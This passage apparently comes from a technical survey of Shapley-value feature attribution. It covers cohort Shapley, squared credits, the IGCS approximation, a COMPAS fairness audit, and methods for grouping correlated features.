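Dependence matters less in their other data set, which covers 1,045 passengers of the *Titanic*. The same test classified 86 percent of the artificial points as realistic, compared with 90 to 96 percent of held-out passengers. Mase and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts survival from sex, ticket class, age, fare and two counts of family members on board. They treated two passengers as similar on a discrete feature if their values matched exactly, and on age or fare if their values differed by less than a tenth of the feature's range.

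Sex was the most important feature overall, followed by class and fare. The credits for individuals also showed patterns. For example, many men outside the lowest class had a negative credit for sex, a positive one for class, and a below-average predicted chance of survival. For passengers with very high or very low predictions, cohort Shapley gave more credit to fare and less to sex than baseline Shapley did. This would be expected from a conditional method, because fare is also evidence of ticket class. These results don't show which method's credits are better, because nobody knows the correct credits for a passenger.

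### Squared credits and global importance

An analyst who wants the importance of a feature across a whole data set cannot simply average its cohort credits. Some cases lie above the mean and others below it, and if the similarity rules sort each feature into fixed bands, the average is exactly zero. Mase and colleagues therefore introduced a squared version, with the value function

$$v_2(S) = \Bigl(\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i \in C_S} f(x_i) - \bar{f}\,\Bigr)^2,$$

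where $\bar f$ is the overall mean prediction. Averaged over all the explained cases, $v_2(S)$ is the variance of the cohort means, which is the part of the variance in the predictions that the features in $S$ account for. The Shapley value is additive, so the average of the squared credits is the Shapley value of this explained variance. Statisticians already used that quantity as a global measure under the name "Shapley effects". The squared version divides it among individual cases.

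The eight-point example shows how this works for the model $x_1 - 2x_2$. Feature 3 gets zero throughout.

| Values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Ordinary credits of 1 and 2 | Total | Squared credits of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1/2, 1 | 1/2 | −1/4, 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1 | 3/2 | 3/4, 3/2 |
| 0, 1 | −1/2, −1 | −3/2 | 3/4, 3/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1/2, −1 | −1/2 | −1/4, 1/2 |

The ordinary credits average zero. The squared credits average 1/4 and 1, the variances of $x_1$ and $2x_2$. In this example, each squared credit is the ordinary credit multiplied by the total. Squared credits can therefore be negative, and they have the opposite sign to the ordinary credits whenever a case lies below the mean. Mase and colleagues call the negative values counter-intuitive. They cause no problem when credits are averaged over cases, but they are awkward when explaining one person's result.

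The link to explained variance holds only if the similarity rules sort the cases into separate bands. If a margin moves with the explained case, as it did for age and fare in the *Titanic* data, the cohorts overlap and the average of $v_2(S)$ is no longer exactly a variance. This may be why Mase and colleagues found small numerical differences between the two measures on that data.

The global measure also dilutes importance across redundant variables. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives an example in which $p$ redundant variables each have a Shapley effect of $1/p$. Weak variables can get substantial effects through their dependence on stronger ones.

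### What the exact calculation costs

Exact cohort credits require a mean for each of the $2^d$ cohorts, and the Shapley formula combines these means in $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$ differences. That is 192 differences per passenger for the six *Titanic* features and 53,248 per area for the 13 Boston features. On a desktop computer, explaining all the passengers took about 6 seconds and explaining all the areas took 24 minutes. Baseline Shapley took 22 seconds for the passengers and more than two and a half hours for the areas, because it had to run the model on new points. With 30 features, the cohort method would need about 16 billion differences per case.

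The usual solution is to sample random orders in which the features enter. In the overview, Mase and colleagues expect this to work well unless nearly all the differences are negligible, which they consider unlikely. But this is quite likely with very many features, because each new requirement removes cases, and once only the explained case remains in the cohort, every later feature in that order gets zero.

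### A version for many features

Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, replaced the strict cohorts with gradual ones. They first released the method in 2022 and call it IGCS, for integrated gradient cohort Shapley. Each feature $j$ has a setting $z_j$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the similarity rule for that feature has no effect, and at 1 it excludes every dissimilar case. Between the two, it reduces their weight. If $J_i$ is the set of features on which case $i$ differs from the explained case, the weight of case $i$ is

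$$w_i(z) = \prod_{j \in J_i} (1 - z_j),$$

and the value is the weighted mean of the predictions. When every setting is 0 or 1, this is an ordinary cohort mean.

The method then raises all the settings together from 0 to 1. At a common setting $\alpha$, a case that differs on $k$ features has weight $(1-\alpha)^k$, so the least similar cases lose their weight first. At each step, the method calculates how much of the change in the weighted mean is due to each feature's setting. A feature's credit is the sum of these amounts over all steps. One step takes time proportional to the number of cases times the number of features, and 50 steps were enough in one of the tests.

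In the eight-point example with the model $x_1 - 2x_2$, IGCS reproduces the exact credits. With seven points it gives about −0.59, 0.99 and 0.03, while the exact credits are −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03. Hama and colleagues argue that the approximation should improve with more features. They prove that with many features, the explained case carries almost all the weight for nearly all combinations of settings, and that the weighted mean at those combinations is close to a type of function for which IGCS and the exact method give the same credits.

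The proof makes close agreement plausible but does not bound the error, so the experiments are important. IGCS follows a single path through the possible settings, and much of the change in the mean happens near the start of that path, where the other cases still carry weight and the argument does not apply.

One experiment used electron collisions recorded at CERN. A neural network predicted the mass of a pair of particles from 16 features, few enough for the exact method. For each of 2,000 held-out collisions, Hama and colleagues ranked the features by credit and then introduced them in that order. A ranking scores well if the early features change the result a lot. One version of the test used the cohort mean as the result, and the other used the model's output as one collision's values replaced another's.

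| Method | Score by cohort mean | Score by model output |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| IGCS | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | not computed | 18.5 |

Integrated gradients is an older method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight line between two cases. Only scores in the same column are comparable, because the two versions used different pairs of cases. IGCS comes close to the exact method in both columns, which is the result Hama and colleagues were looking for. In the rest of the table, as in the LendingClub experiment, conditional methods do better when the test measures cohort means and marginal methods do better when it measures the effect of changing inputs, so the scores cannot be used to tell which definition of importance is right.

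The other experiment used 1,024 yes-or-no features of molecular structure to predict whether a molecule prefers to dissolve in fat or in water. The number of differences the exact method would need has more than 300 digits. IGCS took about half a second per molecule and scored 0.32 on the cohort-mean test. Random sampling of cohort credits scored 0.05 in the same time and only 0.15 after 75 seconds and 500,000 samples.

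For two molecules, Hama and colleagues found that the signs and rough sizes of the credits agreed with chemical knowledge. For instance, nitrogen makes a molecule more soluble in water, and its presence had a negative credit. However, the largest negative credit for both molecules went to an absent structure. Hama and colleagues cite an earlier project in which chemists found Kernel SHAP explanations unusable because so much of the credit went to absent structures. IGCS makes cohort credits practical to compute, but absent structures can still receive large credits.

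### Other ways to avoid impossible cases

Several recent tools also use resemblance or known constraints but still run the model on artificial cases. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) includes the empirical method of Aas and colleagues, which gives the most weight to observations that resemble the explained case on the known features. The method combines these observations' values for the absent features with the explained case's values for the known ones. With exact matches, this produces real cases and the same means as a cohort. With approximate matches, the package holds the applicant's income at its true value but may create an applicant who never existed, while cohort Shapley uses only real applicants but lets their incomes vary within the margin.

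*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) keeps the artificial cases but requires them to obey the rules of the database. In its loan example, each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Kernel SHAP pairs a 35-year-old applicant's age with the life stage "older", taken from someone aged 63, and gives life stage the largest credit, 0.23. RelShap changes the life stage to "middle" whenever it uses the age of 35, so life stage gets zero credit and age gets the most.

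Such constraints exclude fewer combinations than cohort Shapley does. They rule out a 35-year-old in the wrong life stage, but not a combination that is merely very unlikely. They also allow realistic combinations that happen to be missing from the data, which Mase and colleagues accept could be useful. Cohort Shapley can still include impossible combinations if the records contain errors. For example, if a clerk has typed a birth date that falls after the graduation date, that impossible person can enter a cohort.

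Two methods from 2026 rely on pretrained networks instead of similarity rules. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on tabular data to estimate the usual conditional value function. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is closer to cohort Shapley in what it requires, since it produces attributions from the data and predictions without access to the model. But a lender using it could not show a rejected applicant the cases behind the explanation, which cohort Shapley allows.

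## Crediting a feature the model never used

Cohort Shapley can give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. An analyst can add such a feature, for example race, to the data and measure how the average prediction changes when the cohort includes only people of the same race. Mase and his co-authors used this property to audit COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Researchers disagree about whether an unused feature should ever get credit.

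### Why the marginal credit must be zero

Suppose a model has no input for race, $r$. The marginal value function sets the known inputs and averages over the rest, so adding race to the known features leaves every average unchanged:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S \cup \{r\}) - v_{\text{marg}}(S) = 0 \quad \text{for every } S.$$

Race is then a null player, and its credit is zero whatever the data look like. Under the conditional value function, the same step gives

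$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S, R = r\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

which differs from zero whenever race helps to predict the output among people who share the known values.

In a made-up example, a program labels defendants high risk (1) if they have more than three prior arrests and low risk (0) otherwise. Half the defendants belong to group A and half to group B. Sixty percent of A and 40 percent of B have more than three arrests, so the average label is 0.5. Learning only that a defendant belongs to A raises the expected label from 0.5 to 0.6. Once the number of arrests is known, group membership adds nothing. Group membership enters first in half of the orders, so its conditional credit is half of the 0.1 increase, or 0.05.

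This holds for every member of A, including those the program labels low risk, and every member of B gets −0.05. The credits can therefore separate the two groups perfectly even when the program reads only arrests.

The size of the credit also depends on which other columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function can differ if only one includes a perfect stand-in for the sensitive feature. If the table above also had a column for neighbourhood that matched group membership exactly, membership would have to enter before both neighbourhood and arrests to get any credit, so its credit would fall from 0.05 to 0.033.

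### Reading, association and cause

An investigator might want to know whether the program reads race, whether its outputs are associated with race, or whether race caused the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines irrelevance in each sense. A program does not read a feature if some function of the other inputs matches the program's output for every input. Its outputs are not associated with the feature if the two are statistically independent, either across everyone or among people who are alike in other respects. The feature has no causal effect if intervening to change it would not change the distribution of outcomes.

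A feature's causal effect on a model's output can differ from its association with that output when other features are held fixed. Suppose police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct. Race then affects the number of arrests, which affects the risk score, even though the program never reads race. Among people with the same number of arrests, race and the score could have no association despite this causal effect. Raskutti and colleagues give an abstract version of this case, in which one variable affects another only through a third.

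A zero marginal credit is therefore weak evidence of fairness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which the protected feature is the square of another feature and a linear model uses only that other feature. The protected feature gets zero marginal credit, but anyone who knows the model can work out the protected feature's value exactly from a prediction. Even a feature that the model uses can get zero credit if its positive and negative contributions cancel, as Raskutti and colleagues note.

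### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS, made by Northpointe, sorts defendants into deciles of risk. In 2016 the journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues published the scores and later arrests of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the tool was biased against Black people. They reported that race was not among the tool's inputs. The formula is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot run it on altered cases, but cohort Shapley needs only the published scores.

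Mase and his co-authors published the audit in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* and revised it in their 2023 overview. From 6,172 defendants they kept the 5,278 who were Black or white. They used five features:

- race
- gender
- age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45)
- prior arrests (0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, or more than 10)
- whether the charge was a felony

Two defendants counted as similar on a feature if they fell in the same category. The audit treated deciles 5 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

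The table gives the average credit of race in the 2021 version, in percentage points. Each row uses a different quantity in place of the model's prediction.

| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | +6.7 | −10.1 |
| New arrest within two years | +3.2 | −4.8 |
| New arrest minus label (residual) | −3.5 | +5.4 |
| False positive | +2.2 | −3.3 |
| False negative | −1.4 | +2.1 |

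Race raised the expected label for every Black defendant and lowered it for every white defendant. The credits were larger in magnitude for men, at 7.2 points for Black men and −11.2 for white men, compared with 4.5 for Black women and −6.5 for white women.

Mase and colleagues present these as individual effects, but defendants with the same combination of feature categories have the same cohorts and therefore the same credits, even if COMPAS labelled one of them high risk and another low risk. The five features allow only 120 combinations, so the average combination covers at least 44 defendants. The credits explain the average label for defendants with the same combination.

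The average credits of all five features add up to the gap between the two groups. The rate of high-risk labels was 9.8 points above the overall rate for Black defendants and 14.8 points below it for white defendants, a gap of 24.6 points. Race is credited with 16.8 points of this gap, prior arrests with 4.0, age with 3.0, the charge with 0.7 and gender with 0.1.

Race would get the whole 24.6 points if it always entered first, but it enters first in only a fifth of the orders. Its average over all orders is 16.8, so it must contribute about 15 points on average in the others, where at least one other feature is already known. Most of the association therefore remains after partial matching on the other features.

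This could happen without COMPAS using race. Northpointe developed the tool with more features than the Broward data contain, and some of the missing ones may be associated with race. The categories are also coarse. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old count as similar in age, so race can still carry information about age within that band. Mase and his co-authors cite Cynthia Rudin and others, who found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. That finding fits the explanation based on coarse categories, though it doesn't rule out the one based on missing features.

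### What the residuals add

The residual is 1 if the tool labelled a defendant low risk and they were arrested again, −1 if it labelled them high risk and they were not, and 0 if the label was right. Because the Shapley value is additive, the credit for the residual is the credit for the new arrest minus the credit for the label. For Black defendants that is 3.2 − 6.7 = −3.5 points. Race is associated with new arrests in the same direction as with the labels, but less strongly.

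Mase and his co-authors conclude that Black defendants reoffend less than predicted and white defendants more. Both versions of the audit also give −3.5 and 5.4 points as the two groups' average residuals, which seems to be a mistake, because these are the credits of race alone. In the 2021 tables, the credits of all five features sum to −4.4 and 6.9 points relative to the overall average, so the gap between the groups' average residuals should be about 11.3 points instead of 8.9.

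Gender has the largest residual credits. Being a woman lowers the residual by 8.3 points on average, and being a man raises it by 2.0. Gender has almost no average credit for the label, but being a woman lowers the expected rate of new arrests by 8.5 points. The tool's labels therefore overstate women's risk, at least by this measure. The label credit also differs by race, averaging +2.5 points for white women and −2.5 for Black women.

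A negative residual credit does not prove that the underlying score overstates a group's risk, because the audit turned ten deciles into a yes-or-no prediction. Suppose a score correctly gives every member of one group a 60 percent chance of a new arrest and every member of another group a 40 percent chance. A cut-off at 50 percent labels everyone in the first group high risk and everyone in the second low risk, so the average residual is −0.4 in the first group and +0.4 in the second. These residuals have the same signs as in the COMPAS audit, even though the score is right about both groups.

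The choice of error rate was also at the centre of the original dispute. Angwin and her colleagues objected that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate, which is the share of people not arrested again whom the tool had labelled high risk. Defenders of COMPAS looked instead at how often a high-risk label turned out to be correct. The two standards are linked by an identity,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}),$$

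where $p$ is the group's rate of new arrests, PPV the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. If PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, a group with $p = 0.5$ has a false positive rate of 40 percent and a group with $p = 0.4$ has one of 27 percent. When groups have different arrest rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three measures.

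The false-positive row in the table depends on both the prediction and whether the defendant was arrested again, because only defendants who were not rearrested can be false positives. Mase et al. therefore repeated the analysis using only those defendants. The race credits of Black and white defendants, which had overlapped slightly, were then clearly separated, and the disadvantage for Black defendants was stronger.

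### How certain the credits are

Mase and colleagues estimated sampling uncertainty with 1,000 repetitions of their Bayesian bootstrap, drawing the random weights from an exponential distribution with mean 1. They did not need to retrain COMPAS because Northpointe had developed it on separate data.

The average race credit for the residual was significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for white defendants, among both men and women. Averaged over all men or all women, it was close to zero because the two effects nearly cancelled. Mase and his co-authors plotted the bootstrap distributions but did not print interval endpoints, so it is hard to say how precise the estimates are beyond their sign. They also bootstrapped the credits of one Black defendant with an extreme race credit. The uncertainty was larger, as expected, and they note that they did not correct for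 choosing this person after seeing the data.

The bootstrap measures only how much the results depend on which defendants were in the sample. It does not account for the age bands, the cut-off at decile 5 or the missing features. Mase and his co-authors acknowledge that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects. They draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They think the data are probably inadequate for judging its merits, partly because the defendants may not have been at the stage of the legal process for which the tool was designed.

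### Is credit for an unread feature a mistake?

Janzing and colleagues would call it a mistake to credit a feature the model never used, because they ask only how the values someone enters into a program affect its output. If the program has no field for race, there is no entry for race to change, so a positive credit for race misdescribes the program.

The null player property applies to the conditional value function $v$, not to the model $f$, which the reader probably cares about. Because $v$ depends on race even when $f$ does not, the property does not prevent race from receiving credit.

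The experiments by Janzing and his co-authors add little to this argument. They fitted or simulated linear models and compared marginal and conditional credits with a known correct answer. In one test they drew four features at random from smartphone sensor data, used three to predict the fourth, and repeated this 1,000 times. The marginal credits were closer to the correct answer, but they had defined that answer as the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, which is the marginal credit of a linear model.

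Kumar and her co-authors report both sides of this question, though they are sometimes counted among the critics. They cite Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model never used, and Philip Adler and others, who want audits to detect indirect influence. Redlining is an example of indirect influence, because the lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

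Mase and his co-authors call the ability to credit an unused feature "desirable" and consider it essential for fairness audits. An analyst who doesn't want to credit an unused feature such as race can leave it out of the table. The researchers accept that such credit would be a poor guide for a loan applicant, who could not change the decision by changing a feature the model ignores. They also warn in their original paper on the method that a large credit for a protected feature "is not in itself proof of redlining" and that further investigation would be needed.

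Each position seems right about the question it addresses. A lender could not list race as a reason in a refusal notice just because race received cohort credit, since the reasons must be factors the lender scored. But a regulator who accepted a marginal credit of zero as evidence of fairness would clear every lender that removed race from its inputs, including one that redlines.

### What an investigator could conclude

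From the COMPAS audit, an investigator could conclude that high-risk labels are associated with race, that this association is stronger than the one between race and new arrests, and that it mostly remains after partial matching on the other features. The marginal credit of race would add no information, since anyone who accepts that race is not an input already knows that this credit is zero. Marginal credits for the actual inputs could be useful, but calculating them requires access to the model.

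To find out whether COMPAS uses race as an input, the investigator would need its list of inputs or permission to run it with altered entries. To look for a stand-in for race, they could test how well each input predicts race and whether it helps predict new arrests among defendants of the same race. An input that predicts race well but predicts new arrests poorly within a racial group would be suspicious.

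Another useful test is whether race still predicts the score among defendants who match on everything else. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a method for this, CONDOR, which needs only the features, the protected attribute and the ranking. It removes the part of the ranking and of the protected attribute that the other features can predict, then measures the remaining association. This would avoid the coarse age bands. But if COMPAS uses inputs that the investigator does not have, any remaining association could come from those inputs rather than from race.

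With access to the model, the investigator could also use Ferrara's Equal Treatment Inspector, which tests whether a second model can predict the protected attribute from the Shapley credits of the other features. It can detect a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the overall rates look equal. But it would also flag the made-up program that reads only arrests. That program's credits reveal who has many arrests, which is enough to guess group membership correctly 60 percent of the time. Ferrara counts such indirect dependence as unequal treatment, but someone who regards prior arrests as a legitimate factor may disagree.

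None of these tests can establish what caused the arrests. That would require evidence about policing and offending. The outcome in the audit is also an arrest, so any bias in policing would affect both the tool's inputs and the outcome used to judge it.

### Grouping race with its correlates

An analyst might try to avoid the dispute by grouping race with the features correlated with it. Suppose everyone in racial group A lives in one neighbourhood and everyone in racial group B lives in another, with equal numbers in each. One program adds 10 points to the risk score of anyone in group A. Another adds 10 points to the score of anyone in A's neighbourhood and does not use race. Both programs add 10 points for a member of A, against an average of 5 across everyone.

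| Feature the program reads | Marginal credits of membership and neighbourhood | Conditional credits of membership and neighbourhood | Credit of both as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| membership | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 |
| neighbourhood | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 |

Both value functions give the pair 5 points, so they now agree. But the total is the same whether or not the program reads group membership, so the analyst needs the separate marginal credits to tell whether it does. If the analyst uses the Owen value to divide the 5 points within the pair, the two value functions disagree again.

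In the COMPAS audit, race, prior arrests and age together receive 9.5 of the 9.8 points credited to all five features for Black defendants. That total would be a reasonable measure of how far the labels differ with race and two of its correlates. A court could not use it to determine whether the difference came from race or from criminal records.

An investigator interested in race would do better to keep it separate and group the other four features. Race would then enter first in half of the orders and last in the other half. Its contribution when it enters first reflects the whole gap in labels, and its contribution when it enters last reflects the gap between Black and white defendants who match on the other four features. Reporting both numbers would be more informative than reporting their average.

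## How the choice of groups and similarity rules changes the answer

An investigator who groups race with neighbourhood gets a different explanation from one who keeps race separate, even if both use the same model, data and value function. The product example shows how large such differences can be. Its model multiplies features 2 and 3, and feature 1 is an unused copy of feature 2. Two of the three features can be paired in three ways, and each pairing has its own Owen values.

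| Grouping | Conditional credits of 1, 2, 3 | Marginal credits of 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3} | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

In the last grouping, the conditional credit of feature 2 is zero, even though the model uses it. The permitted orders are 1, 3, 2; 3, 1, 2; 2, 1, 3; and 2, 3, 1. Feature 2 enters either last, when its copy, feature 1, has already supplied its information, or first, when the expected prediction stays at 0 because feature 3 is unknown. Feature 1, which the model ignores, gets the credit in one of the four orders (3, 1, 2), so its share is 1/4.

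The conditional game is a sum of simple games with weight 1 on {1, 3}, 1 on {2, 3} and −1 on {1, 2, 3}. The Owen value divides the weight on a pair equally, whether or not the two features share a group, so the grouping affects only how the −1 is divided. When two features are grouped, each gets a quarter of it and the feature left alone gets half. The marginal game has only the weight on {2, 3}, so its credits don't depend on the grouping. The three-way term comes entirely from the duplicate column, so dependence in the data can make conditional credits sensitive to the grouping even when the model is a simple product.

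Group totals can also differ between the conditional and marginal value functions. When features 1 and 3 form one player, that player gets 1 under the conditional value function and 1/2 under the marginal one. The two value functions would be equal if the groups were independent, but this grouping makes them dependent by putting the two copies in different groups.

### Groups based on meaning

Jullum and his co-authors grouped the car insurer's features by meaning. Such groups are easy to explain to a customer, but experts can disagree about them, for example about whether a debt-to-income ratio belongs with debt or with income. For credit models, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, propose grouping two features if the lender could record the same information in another way, if one is a ratio that uses the other, or if an increase in one is always worse than the same increase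 in the other.

The first test uses a model that predicts default from the number of payments less than three months late, the number more than three months late, and a third feature. The prediction to be explained is for an applicant with 40 payments more than three months late and none less than three months late. Either those 40 payments or the third feature alone would raise the predicted probability of default from almost 0 to almost 1. The Shapley values of the two payment features sum to about 1/2. If the lender instead records the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, the sum rises to about 2/3, although the applicant and the predictions are the same. If the two payment features are treated as one player, they get 1/2 whichever way the lender records the payments.

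Summed credits can also move in the wrong direction. In another example, when the number of late payments rises from 2 to 4, the summed credit of that feature and the amount owed falls from 1.33 to 1.16, while the group credit stays at about 1. Chen and colleagues found a similar reversal for one client in a public credit data set with ten features. When one of the client's late payments moved from the 30-day category to the 60-day category, the summed credit of the late-payment features fell under baseline Shapley but not under the Owen value.

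These examples are good evidence that it matters whether late payments enter the calculation together. However, they compare a group's credit with a sum under one fixed grouping, so they don't show how much a different grouping would change the answer.

### Groups based on the data

An expert may not know about every dependence in the data, so many analysts use a statistical measure to form groups. Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021), in *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, consider three such measures for speeding up Shapley-type calculations. Principal component analysis combines correlated features into new ones. The variance inflation factor measures how well the other features linearly predict a given feature. Spearman's rank correlation compares only two features at a time, but it also detects curved relationships that consistently rise or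 fall. Ferrettini and colleagues prefer these measures to groups selected by a separate model, because two models can classify the same case differently.

Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which can detect relationships of almost any shape. To compute it, imagine laying a grid over a scatter plot of two features. Mutual information measures how much a point's column in the grid tells us about its row. The coefficient is

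$$\mathrm{MIC}(X,Y) = \sup_G \frac{I(X,Y)|_G}{\log \|G\|},$$

where $I(X,Y)|_G$ is the mutual information on grid $G$ and $\|G\|$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The supremum is, in effect, the highest score that any grid achieves. The result lies between 0, which means that the features are independent, and 1.

Suppose $Y = X^2$ and $X$ is symmetric around zero. The correlation is zero because $Y$ is equally high on both sides. But a grid with two rows and three columns can put the low values of $Y$ in the middle column and the high values in the outer ones, so that the column determines the row. If half the points fall in each row, the mutual information and the divisor are both $\log 2$, and the coefficient is 1.

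Miroshnikov and his co-authors tested this on seven simulated variables in three independent groups. The first had a variable drawn uniformly between $-4\pi$ and $4\pi$, along with noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. The second had one variable, and the third had the two coordinates of points on a noisy circle. Hierarchical clustering merged the most similar variables first, using $1 - \mathrm{MIC}$ as the distance, and recovered all three groups at a threshold of 0.7.

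Clustering at the same threshold, with one minus the absolute correlation as the distance, produced six groups. One contained the first variable and its rescaled copy, and the other five variables each formed their own group. Rank correlation would not have helped with the square or the circle, because both relationships are symmetric and have a rank correlation of zero.

The test shows that correlation can miss strong dependence. It is weaker evidence for the threshold of 0.7, because Miroshnikov and his co-authors used the tree to choose it and knew the correct groups. A threshold of 0 would merge only perfectly dependent features, while a threshold of 1 would put all features in one group, whose credit is the entire gap between the prediction and the average. Coarser groups mix fewer values from different cases, which makes marginal credits more stable, but they give less information about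 individual features.

MIC also measures only pairwise dependence, so it can miss dependence among three or more features. An example is two fair coin tosses and a third feature that records whether they match. Any two of these features are independent, so every coefficient is zero and clustering leaves all three separate, even though any two determine the third. The marginal and conditional value functions still give different credits. If a model returns the match feature, coded 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the coins match, the marginal credits of the two coins and the match feature are 0, 0 and 1/2, while the conditional credits are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3.

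### Groups based on the model

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, choose groups from interactions in the value function. Measure $v$ from the average prediction, so that $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Two sets of features $A$ and $B$ interact if, for some case,

$$v(A \cup B) \neq v(A) + v(B).$$

The method puts interacting features in the same group and gives each group $G$ the credit $v(G)$. No interactions remain between groups, so $v(G)$ is also the group's Shapley value in the group game.

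The algorithm tests one feature for interactions with all the others at once. If it finds any, it splits the others in half and tests each half, repeating until it has isolated the features involved. It adds them to the first feature's group, then looks for features that interact with the enlarged group. The work grows in proportion to $d \log d$ for $d$ features. Real calculations contain small errors, so the algorithm ignores interactions below a threshold.

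When the features of the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ are independent, average zero and all equal 1 in the case explained, each has a Shapley value of 1. Shapley Sets gives feature 1 a value of 1 and the group of features 2 and 3 a value of 2. Sivill and Flach prefer this because changing either feature 2 or feature 3 has twice the effect of changing feature 1.

The groups depend on the value function. In the product example, the marginal value function groups features 2 and 3 with a credit of 1 and puts the unused copy in its own group with a credit of 0. Under the conditional value function, feature 3 interacts with both copies, so all three features form one group with a credit of 1, which is correct but uninformative. Sivill and Flach suggest comparing the two groupings to see whether an interaction comes from the model or from the data.

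Grouping features by correlation or MIC makes a marginal attribution depend on correlations in the data, which the marginal method is meant to ignore, and users may not notice. For example, the made-up fraud classifier needs an unusual amount and at least one of three login signals. It treats an unknown signal as absent, so the value function does not depend on the data. If the login signals were strongly correlated in one country and independent in another, clustering would group them in the first country only. For the same transaction and classifier, the amount would then get 1/2 in the first country and 3/4 in the second.

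Marginal Shapley Sets would give the same answer in both countries, because it groups features by how they interact in the model. But it would put all four signals in one group, since the amount interacts with each login signal. It would also not stop verified income from losing its attribution when the lender retrains its model, because the income model has no interactions and the two incomes would stay in separate groups. Grouping by correlation keeps them together.

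### How well Shapley Sets performed

Sivill and Flach first tested their method on three functions of seven independent features. It found every group correctly and had an average error of zero, while ordinary Shapley values had average errors between 0.34 and 1.14. But Sivill and Flach had defined the correct credit of each feature as the full value of its group. Ordinary Shapley values divide that value among the group's members, so this definition made them wrong. The test shows that the method finds the groups, but not that group credits are better.

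A second, more informative test used data from a linear function of five features, two of them correlated. Sivill and Flach fitted a boosted-tree model, then added an unused copy of one correlated feature and refitted it. The correct credits were the original coefficients times the feature values.

| Method | Error before adding the copy | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley Sets, conditional | 0.071 | 0.074 |
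| Shapley, conditional | 0.073 | 0.150 |
| Shapley, marginal | 0.082 | 0.110 |

Before the copy was added, the differences were small compared with the variation between cases (standard deviations of about 0.03). Adding the copy doubled the error of the conditional Shapley values but barely changed that of Shapley Sets. This supports the claim that grouping protects credits from redundant columns.

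In their third test, Sivill and Flach used three standard data sets and removed the feature each method ranked most important, giving a better score the closer the prediction moved to the average. Shapley Sets did well, but it could remove a whole group at once, while Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP removed one feature. A method that put all the features in one group would score perfectly, because removing them all returns the average prediction. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that the number of features removed may affect the comparison. They also report that the conditional version's groups varied greatly with the interaction threshold, so an analyst who bases groups on the model still has to decide which interactions are small enough to ignore.

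### Partition trees for images

The largest comparisons between groupings use images, where the features are pixels. By default, SHAP's Partition explainer repeatedly cuts an image in half along its longer side, regardless of what the image shows. ShapBPT, a method by Rashid and colleagues, instead builds a tree to fit each image. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the lowest score for colour variation, area and perimeter. The branches tend to follow the outlines of objects.

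They compared the two trees in seven experiments, with 274 to 621 images each, covering photographs, object detection, facial features and defects in hazelnuts. The comparison also included LIME, which fits a simple model to altered versions of the image, and five methods that use the model's gradients. Two scores measured how the model's output changed as they added or removed the highest-ranked pixels. Two others measured the overlap between those pixels and the object's known outline.

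ShapBPT ranked ahead of the grid overall, and it beat most of the competing methods with only 100 model evaluations. In a further study, 20 people each ranked four explanations for four images.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| GradCAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's grid | 6% | 3.24 |

People in the study found ShapBPT's maps the most helpful, but they may simply have preferred maps with clean outlines. The overlap scores also favour regions that follow outlines. Rashid and his co-authors answer that they judged all the methods under the same conditions, but this does not remove the advantage.

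One experiment with an artificial model helps explain the improvement. The model returned the share of the object's pixels that were visible. Because this model adds up pixels, both trees would give every pixel of the object the same credit and every other pixel zero if evaluations were unlimited. Any difference between the trees must therefore come from the limit on evaluations, which forces the pixels within a large region to share credit equally. Regions that match the object lose less detail. This helps with images that have thousands of pixels, but it is little evidence of a benefit for a loan model with 20 features, where an analyst can often finish the calculation.

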